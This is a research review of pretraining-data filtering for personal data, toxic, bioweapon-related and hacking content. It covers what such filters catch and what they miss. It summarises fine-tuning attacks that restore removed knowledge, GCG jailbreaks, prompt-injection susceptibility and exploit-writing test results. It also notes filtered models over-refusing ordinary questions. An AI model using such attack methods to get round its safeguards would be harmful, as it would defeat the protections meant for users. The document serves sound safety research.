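Secret scanners such as TruffleHog can find the API keys that email and phone patterns miss, but Demir and colleagues' survey showed that nearly all the strings these scanners flag by format alone are false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem for counting keys than for masking them, because a model loses almost nothing if a developer masks a website's tracking code by mistake.

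The login test removes most of these false alarms, but the developer has to send every candidate to an outside service. The test also leaves in keys that no longer work, which can still teach a model to hardcode credentials.

A scanner is most likely to miss passwords that people made up, because they could be any word, while an API key may start with fixed characters and have a fixed length. The scanner can look for a nearby label such as "password =", but documentation and sample code often put fake passwords after the same label.

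### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can use the surrounding words. BigCode used one called StarPII to mask names, email addresses, keys, passwords, IP addresses and usernames in the code and programmers' discussions for its StarCoder2 models. In the discussions, it replaced each participant's username with a numbered label, so the model could still follow who was replying to whom. It masked fewer types of data in some other sources, such as academic papers, where it masked only email addresses.

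OpenAI (2026) trained its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data, partly to tell real secrets from fake ones in software development. OpenAI used a larger model from the GPT-5 family to label public training examples that lacked labels, so the filter may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

Detectors of this kind still find some types of data much more reliably than others. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares several, each set to flag no more than 0.25% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. In a separate test set, all of them found more than 99% of email addresses. For credit card numbers, the paper's own detector found 99% and two others found 61% and 72%.

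The results for driving licence numbers depended heavily on the labels. With the test set's original labels, the paper's detector found 60% and a competitor found 30%. When the researchers applied their own definitions to the same examples, the figures rose to 95% and 87%. A detector can therefore have low recall because its developers and the people who labelled the test used different definitions.

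Classifiers can also score whole documents for harmful content. The Apertus team trained one for each of nine languages and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. This quota didn't depend on how much of the text was toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four-fifths of the dropped documents are harmless. If 10% of the documents are toxic, at least half of the toxic ones stay in.

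Most of the training examples for these classifiers concerned prejudice (based on race, sex, religion or disability), violence and abuse. None of the categories covered fraud or hacking, so a politely written guide to stealing card numbers could easily get a low score. The two toxicity classifiers that *The Common Pile v0.1* describes probably have the same weakness, because they were trained on a collection of toxic comments.

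Simpler classifiers are faster but miss more. For Dolma 3, the Allen Institute replaced a 140-million-parameter topic classifier with a much simpler one that could sort billions of pages. In a test on 20,000 pages, the simpler classifier was right about 89% of the pages it labelled adult content, but it found only 57.5% of the adult pages. The institute used these labels to balance topics, not to filter out unsafe pages. Using them to remove adult pages would leave more than two-fifths of those pages in the corpus.

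### Review by a language model

The Allen Institute used language models to check the academic PDFs in Dolma 3. It ran Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the first page of each PDF to look for government ID numbers, login details and sensitive facts about a named person. It used a smaller Gemma model to identify the type of document from the first 5,000 characters. It then wrote filtering rules based on whether each type was meant for the public. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but the rules remove only the bank statement.

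This step removed about 7.6 million of 156 million PDFs (4.9%). It can use context that pattern matching can't, but it would miss a list of patients in an appendix because the models read only the beginning of each PDF.

*Olmo 3* describes no step for filtering personal data out of the web pages, which supply 76% of the training tokens, probably because checking them would take too much computation. A model needs roughly 2 calculations per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on one. Using Gemma 3 12B to check 700 tokens from each of the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication would take about two-thirds as much computation as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

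Developers can reduce the cost by having a large model label a sample, then training a small classifier on those labels. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to judge the quality of web pages for Beam, an open model. The large model labelled several hundred thousand documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the small classifier scored 0.95 at predicting the large model's labels on new pages, and an even simpler classifier trained on the same labels scored 0.85. A developer could use the same method to find criminal text, but Reflection AI reports these scores only for quality.

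### Why rare targets are hard to filter

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a share p of documents contain the target, the filter's recall is r, and it wrongly flags a share f of clean documents. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

A filter might catch 95% of the documents that contain the target material and wrongly flag 0.25% of the rest. If one document in 1,000 contained the material, about 28% of the flagged documents would be real cases, but if only one in 100,000 did, the share would fall to 0.4%. At that lower rate, in a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, the filter would find about 92,000 of the 97,000 real cases and wrongly flag about 24 million clean documents. The developer could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a document, but the filter would then miss more real cases.

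Rarity also makes recall difficult to measure. People can check precision by reading only what the filter flagged, but to check recall they have to find what it missed. Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile has about one detected real phone number (without a country code) for every 1.4 million tokens. Someone who read random passages at 250 words a minute would need about 7,000 hours to find 100 of them. The researchers therefore measured only precision, and added that hiring many people to read the documents would itself expose personal data.

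Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of the documents likely to contain the target, then weighting the results to correct for this. A document that had probability π of being read counts as 1/π documents in the total. Suppose reviewers read one in ten flagged documents and find 90 real cases, then read one in 10,000 unflagged documents and find five. The filter has then caught an estimated 900 cases and missed 50,000, so its estimated recall is below 2%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five unflagged documents, but precision alone doesn't measure missed cases at all.

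Reflection AI used this kind of sampling to test a filter that flags scanned pages where the company's text-recognition model got stuck repeating text. The filter had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. So developers can measure recall for a rare problem in a very large corpus.

Another option is to label a smaller collection completely. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of 400,000 documents in which people marked sensitive data by hand. The researchers tested four widely used detectors for US Social Security numbers on 1,773 of the marked documents.

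| Detector | Share of documents with a Social Security number that it found |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 97% |
| Google DLP | 93% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% |
| Microsoft Azure | 70% |

These detectors would probably do worse on most other sensitive data, because Social Security numbers have a regular format. Of the 11 types of sensitive data the researchers recorded, seven were not covered by any of the four detectors. Language models aren't necessarily better at detection. The audit cites another 2026 study in which they did worse than a pattern-based method at finding Social Security numbers.

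### What each mistake costs

A key or address that the filter misses stays in the training data, where the model may memorise it. When the filter flags a harmless number by mistake, masking the number changes only a few characters, but dropping the document loses everything else in it.

False alarms do more harm in code, where a mask can replace a number that a program needs. The Apertus team left code and mathematics unmasked for this reason. Among code files, the pipeline in *The Common Pile v0.1* masks only HTML. These choices avoid breaking code, but they also leave personal data in it.

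Dropping documents can also remove more writing by or about some groups than others. The RefinedWeb developers filtered adult pages by web address partly because earlier research had found that content classifiers removed too much text from minorities, and that lists of banned words removed legal and medical pages. A filter for criminal content could also remove advice for fraud victims. Mendu and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged pages that only reported an incident.

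Ordinary quality filters can also remove text that developers want. Reflection AI tested a standard set of rules on the technical web pages it had chosen for Beam. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text, about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Some methods keep the text but stop the model from learning to predict certain tokens. *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses an existing model's probabilities to identify private tokens. The new model still receives these tokens as context, so flagging one by mistake does less damage to the surrounding text than deleting it would. But the existing model has to process the corpus first. In the paper's experiments, that model had 20 billion parameters, while the model trained from scratch was GPT-2-small.

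The Apertus team used a version that takes less compute and skips about 2% of tokens regardless of content. This works well to stop a model from copying long passages, because a passage of several hundred tokens will almost certainly have gaps. But a 20-token key has about a two-thirds chance of having no gap at all (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

### Languages other than English

Email addresses look much the same in every language, but most other things developers filter out don't. Subramani and colleagues' patterns for finding phone numbers cover only the United States and Canada, so their count for The Pile omits numbers from other countries. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but its toxicity filters covered only nine. Those nine include several of the web's most common languages, so the filters covered a much larger share of the text than of the languages.

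Filters based on word lists need a new list for each language. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a German model translated the keywords in an English filter and adjusted its limits. They also changed the profanity filter to drop a page only if listed words make up a large enough share of its text, whereas an optional filter for C4 drops any page that contains one. A translated list can still miss slang that has no English equivalent.

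Minamoto and colleagues say that existing pipelines in Japan combine lists of personal names and sensitive terms with a simple classifier. These pipelines reduce risk but aren't meant to find every sensitive fact. For example, a sentence can reveal someone's illness without using any word on the lists.

Better tests for personal-data detectors are becoming available. *REDACT* (2026) describes 13,427 test records in 25 languages, with labels for 51 types of personal data. Each language has at least 453 records, so researchers can compare a detector's performance across languages. But language models generated the records, and detectors may do worse on real web pages, which are messier. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluates OpenAI's detector on 32 test sets in several languages, but it has a similar limitation because all the text was artificial or fully anonymised. Using real personal data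 would make the tests more realistic but expose the people it describes.

### What developers disclose

The table summarises what five developers say they did.

| Model or corpus | Personal data | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, except in code and mathematics | Dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages |
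| Common Pile | Masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in text and HTML | Used two classifiers trained on toxic comments |
| Dolma 3 | Removed 4.9% of academic PDFs; describes no step for web pages | Blocked spam and adult sites |
| StarCoder2 | Masked up to six types of data, depending on the source | Scanned code and programmers' discussions for malware |
| Beam | Removed or masked sensitive data | Filtered out adult content |

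Reflection AI says it removed sensitive personal data from all of the pretraining text for Beam. In describing this step, the company doesn't say how the filter worked, how much it removed or how often it was wrong, though the same report gives precision and recall for the filters that catch repetitive and blank pages. One possible reason is that those pages make a model worse at the tasks developers test, while a leaked phone number doesn't.

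The largest laboratories disclose even less about their filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the training data includes text from Common Crawl, and mentions filtering for quality and safety and "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". It doesn't specify which kinds of personal information the filters target or how much remains.

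In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't say in that passage what the classifiers look for. A system card is a developer's public report on a model and its safety tests, and most of it usually concerns the finished model. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has about a page on training data.

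OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested their filters without publishing the results, so these short descriptions aren't evidence that the filters are poor. But outsiders can't compare these companies' filters with the ones used for open corpora, or tell whether a newer model's training data is cleaner than an older one's. Reflection AI says its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

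## Does removing dangerous text make a model less capable of harm?

Even a very accurate filter achieves little if the model can learn the same thing from the text that remains. Researchers can test this directly by training two models on the same data, except that one model's data has been filtered, and comparing what the models can do. Few have done this because pretraining is expensive, and most of their evidence comes from biology and medicine.

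### Models trained without bioweapons-related text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once, so that every model trained on the same total amount.

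The researchers wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a substitute for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques. Its questions are related to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. The test comes with 24,453 biology documents.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each web page for keywords that a language model extracted from those documents. About 92% of pages contain fewer than two of the keywords and stay in the corpus without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier separates the worrying pages from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

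The "strong" filter dropped every document with two or more keywords, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later material. The "weak" filter did the same to the web pages but used the classifier on the later material, where it removed only 5.0%. So even the weak filter relied on keywords alone for most of the training data, and both filters must have removed a lot of harmless biology.

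Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50%. To reduce the effect of such shortcuts, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the choices together, and they compare the probability it assigns to each one.

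On this second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a post-training method called circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text could have effects that such tests don't measure. The models were also weaker than others of their size, so small losses might be more noticeable in a stronger model.

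### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model on a small batch of text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 biology documents. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, which used 305 million tokens.

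The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still did no better on the biology questions. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while filtering leaves much less to recover.

The protection is modest in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good documents than running the training, and point out that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, though an attacker wouldn't need the tests.

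*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes part of the explanation. It argues that how quickly a model relearns also depends on how its parameters are arranged, so slow relearning doesn't prove that information is missing.

Developers might be able to make relearning even harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. To restore normal performance at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical articles as with filtering alone.

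Some developers of biology models already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, which models DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Fine-tuning on those genomes can restore some of the risky abilities, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

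### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still understand facts that had been filtered out of their training data.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

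This failure may matter little if the attacker could read the abstract themselves. It matters more if the model can explain or combine documents that the attacker couldn't understand without help. If the model runs only on a company's own servers, the failure could even be useful, because the company could train a filtered model and let trusted biologists connect it to a database of the missing material.

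### Knowledge and willingness

Other researchers had less encouraging results when they filtered out toxic text. Two earlier studies found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently protect against fine-tuning. A prompt containing a few examples of bad behaviour also got the filtered models to misbehave.

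These findings suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn to comply from millions of harmless examples of people answering questions, and it needs no specialist knowledge to be insulting.

The researchers call this explanation speculative. It fits their results, but the studies differed in their models, filters and attacks as well as in the kind of text removed.

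### Removing words instead of whole documents

A news story about farming might contain two sentences on treating a disease. A document filter must keep or drop the whole story, while a token filter can remove just those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology.

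They tested two kinds of token filter. Loss masking, also used in *Surprise Masking*, keeps the medical words as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a neutral marker, which deletes more information but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when it predicts text badly, on medical articles. They then calculated how much computation the filter had in effect wasted:

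slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both kinds of filter worked better as the models grew.

The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks because it probably relies on extending the trend beyond the models tested. In these experiments, the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation would have about 20 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √7,000), which is smaller than any model in the stated range.

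Filtering also had a large effect on other tests. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining. Loss masking required three times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. But the two teams used different measures and defences, and medical facts may be harder to remove by document because they appear in many pages on other subjects.

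Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, though not at other sciences or the humanities. At 521 million parameters, it reduced biology performance less than document filtering did when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge.

Filtering also requires labeling the tokens. Like Reflection AI, the researchers trained a small classifier on labels from a larger model, in this case based on that model's internal activity. Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, but filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few wrong labels. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens, but the model then gets worse at everything unless it is larger.

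A model trained on data with medical text filtered out can still learn which medical questions to refuse, but this depends on how the text was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model had learned to treat unfamiliar words as a sign that it should refuse. If so, token filtering would be less useful for finer distinctions, such as answering questions about one disease but not another.

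They don't recommend relying on filtering alone, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. For knowledge with legitimate uses, they suggest a filtered model for the public and a full version for trusted users. A developer could make the full version by training the filtered model further on the text that was filtered out.

### Does this carry over to hacking?

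Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes offensive security text from a language model's pretraining data and then measures how well the model hacks. No major laboratory appears to have said it filters out such text. BigCode removed the files its malware scan flagged, but did not train a second model with those files included.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien is interested in testing whether a filter can remove hacking knowledge without harming ordinary programming skills. O'Brien calls this "plausibly difficult", but had expected biology to be difficult too.

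Part of the difficulty is deciding what to remove. WMDP has a cybersecurity section as well as a biology one. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests ways to suppress knowledge after pretraining, the researchers checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, which anyone who runs a server needs to know.

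Defenders need much of the text that could help attackers. A write-up of a software flaw helps readers fix it or exploit it. *RedSage* (2026) describes a classifier that finds cybersecurity pages in FineWeb for training a security assistant. A developer could use a similar classifier to remove those pages, but would lose the defensive advice along with the attacks.

Filtering may also miss the main source of a model's hacking skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks often depend on general reasoning and programming, not on memorised exploits. A model that understands how a program handles its input may be able to work out how to break the program, even if nobody has written about its flaws. The model can also look up techniques online. The researchers conclude that defenders should build their own hacking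 agents under strict controls. They did not test filtering, so it remains unclear how much a model's hacking skill depends on security text.

Anthropic's models provide some indirect evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic intentionally avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, but that it still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, which is better at hacking. In one test, the models had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In another, they had to find and exploit flaws in open-source software without hints.

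| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Open-source software: targets with at least a relevant crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, so the results measure ability, not willingness. They suggest that a model can become a capable hacker without deliberate practice on cybersecurity tasks. But the system card mentions data filtering only in general terms, and Opus 5 may well have trained on many exploit write-ups, so its results don't show what removing security text would achieve.

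Anthropic had tried to limit hacking skill in an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". In that statement, the company doesn't say whether this involved filtering.

Filtering pretraining data also can't remove skills that a model develops through practice later in training. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that practises programming this way may spend a long time reading unfamiliar code, finding out why it crashes and changing what it does. Much of that practice is also useful for writing exploits.

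If O'Brien and colleagues are right about knowledge, a filter would probably work best on precise facts, such as how to exploit a particular flaw in a particular product. It would probably do much less to stop a model from finding new flaws. A model that could search the web could easily recover even the precise facts.

### Image models trained on "safe" pictures

Research on image generators also suggests that models can produce harmful material without harmful examples. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of captioned images with different shares of unsafe content. A safety classifier had labelled 1.2% of their original 7.94 million images unsafe, for reasons such as violence, nudity or drug use. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images.

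| Training images | Share of generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe (original set) | 20.6% |
| 0% unsafe, according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| 0% unsafe, according to all four classifiers | 13.6% |
| 0% unsafe, real photographs and other web images | 23.1% |

The first four sets consisted mostly or entirely of AI-generated images. Removing unsafe images reduced unsafe output without reducing image quality, but models trained on sets labelled 0% unsafe still produced unsafe images 13.6% to 23.1% of the time.

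On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever its training data, so the rates above don't describe ordinary use. Those rates also depend on which classifier is used to judge the images. For the model trained on the default 0% set, they ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers.

Friedrich and colleagues think the models combine safe elements into unsafe scenes. A model trained on pictures of knives, people and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing without having trained on an image of one. The researchers inferred this mainly by ruling out other explanations and didn't test it directly.

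Some unsafe images probably slipped through the filter. Most of the other three classifiers flagged about 1.0% of the images in the default 0% set as unsafe. The original set's 1.2% of unsafe images added only four percentage points to the rate, so a similar number of missed images could explain a few points but not all 16.6. The stricter filter lowered the rate by three points, which fits this estimate.

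The part of the model that interprets prompts may explain more of the remainder. It came from an existing language model that the researchers did not retrain, so they never filtered its training data, and the "0%" describes only the pictures. When they replaced this part with one designed to be safer, the rate for the default 0% set fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model has to have learned the look of to produce. It made little consistent difference to images of hate and self-harm, which depend more on the context of a scene. This resembles the distinction between knowledge and willingness in language models, but an image that happens to look hateful isn't evidence of a model's attitude.

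The benefit of filtering also shrank after further training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had classified as safe. The rate of unsafe images from the default 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the model became better at drawing in general. It still produced fewer unsafe images than the models trained on unfiltered data.

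Language models might similarly combine harmless facts into harmful instructions, but the instructions have to work, unlike a picture of a weapon, which only has to look convincing. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that missing technical details are harder to fill in than missing pictures.

### The censorship objection

Censors could use the same kind of filter that removes bioweapons research to remove the history of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make models safer are also improving tools for censorship. They say pretraining filters change a model more deeply than other methods do, because a model can't output a fact missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later.

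Their main example is China, where the law requires AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out politically problematic information and building lists of sensitive keywords. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in much the same way but uses a different list of words.

Censorship in one country can also affect models built in another. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that some Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because state censorship has already shaped much of the available text. The models' developers may never have intended to censor anything.

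One reply is that developers already choose what a model trains on. The Allen Institute kept only about 1% of its web documents for Olmo 3, and Ball and Hackemann themselves note that developers routinely remove duplicates, personal data, adult sites and low-quality pages. Keeping bioweapons research in a corpus is a choice too, so refusing to filter by subject doesn't make a developer neutral.

The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that an unfiltered model would be free of editorial choices, but filtering could still be abused. A subject filter tries to delete every copy of a fact, whereas deleting duplicates leaves at least one. Users can notice when a model refuses to answer, but may not realise that its ignorance is deliberate.

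Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but with independent audits and competition between models, so that no single developer controls what people can find out. Audits would be easier if developers published which subjects they filter and the rules they use, even when they can't safely publish the removed documents.

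## Does hostile or criminal text in pretraining make a model behave worse?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds cybercrime text to a language model's pretraining data, or removes it, and measures how the model behaves. Researchers could run a small one. The CrimeBB archive, from which Hassane Amadou and colleagues drew their forum posts, probably holds at least as much hostile text as the closest published experiment used, and each model in that experiment took less than 12 hours to train on 16 graphics processors.

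The studies that do train models on cybercrime text don't test whether pretraining on it makes a model behave worse. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) compiled 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses, including real malware code and phishing campaigns, and fine-tuned seven open models on them. All seven became easier to attack. One model's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

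But fine-tuning trains the model to produce the malicious text as its own answers, whereas offenders' posts in pretraining data are other people's writing, scattered among trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's safety training, so comparing each model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the damage came from the malicious content.

In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to pretraining. They trained two Qwen models further on security text, then post-trained them. Average scores on security tests rose by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Those tests measure knowledge and analysis, though, and most of the source material, such as vulnerability records, detection rules and official guidance, came from defenders.

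The experiments that vary pretraining data and measure the model's behaviour use abusive forum posts, harmful web pages of every kind, or stories about AI. Crime makes up at most a small part of each dataset.

### Pretraining on 4chan

4chan is an anonymous message board with few rules and a lot of abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, mixed posts from its politics board into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models. Every model trained on the same 20.1 billion tokens from the web corpus C4. The researchers added 4chan text in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice with different random starting points.

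To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two public collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Toxigen's prompts concern 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and some of the prompts are abusive. An automatic tool called Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

The researchers also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while preference training uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from a direction that corresponds to toxicity as the model writes. The table compares models trained without 4chan text with models whose training data was 10% 4chan text.

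| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
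| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model was clearly more toxic when its training data included 4chan text. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar pattern in image generators, where more unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output. But after any of the treatments, the language model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it.

The size of the reversal varied a lot. On Toxigen, the difference was less than two points after supervised fine-tuning, which is small for an experiment with two training runs per condition, and more than 11 points after preference training. Li and colleagues picked the 10% mix because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect. But after preference training, the models with 5%, 15% and 20% of 4chan text also scored lower than the clean model.

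Strong steering gave the most striking results but did the most damage. It raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and a Toxigen score of 8.2, while the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a much worse score of 19.8. Even weak steering, which barely raised the 4chan model's loss, brought its Toxigen score below that of the strongly steered clean model.

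The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for text to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test used only 200 requests, so this difference between the models could be due to chance.

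The researchers added the 4chan posts without removing any other text, so the 4chan models also trained on more text. These models couldn't have been harmed by losing clean text, but part of the benefit could come from having more text, or more informal text, of any kind. A useful comparison would be to add an equal amount of polite forum discussion instead.

### Why might abusive text make a model easier to correct?

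Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more abusive text develops a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space those numbers describe. There are more concepts than dimensions, so concepts have to share. The researchers measure how much a concept i overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

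E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another direction or points exactly the opposite way. Reducing a concept with high entanglement also affects concepts whose directions are similar or nearly opposite to its own.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, at least one pattern would have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it had higher entanglement than the others. The difference mostly disappeared as the researchers added more examples of that group. By analogy, toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus such as C4, so adding 4chan text should give it a more separate direction.

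They checked this less directly in the real models, by training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. The probes were more accurate on the model whose training data was 25% 4chan text than on the clean model. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the 4chan model had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

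This explanation fits the steering results well, because steering works directly on such a direction. It is less certain for preference training, which doesn't use the probes. The models might instead have learned that abuse belongs to a particular kind of web page, which would make it easier to train them away from that style later. Under either explanation, the models need examples of abuse to learn the distinction.

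### Filtering harmful pages or rewriting them

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues covered a much wider range of harm, including fraud, hacking and malware. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. Then they gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

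After post-training, nearly all the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety and tested them again. This time, how often the models complied with harmful requests depended on their pretraining.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
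| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

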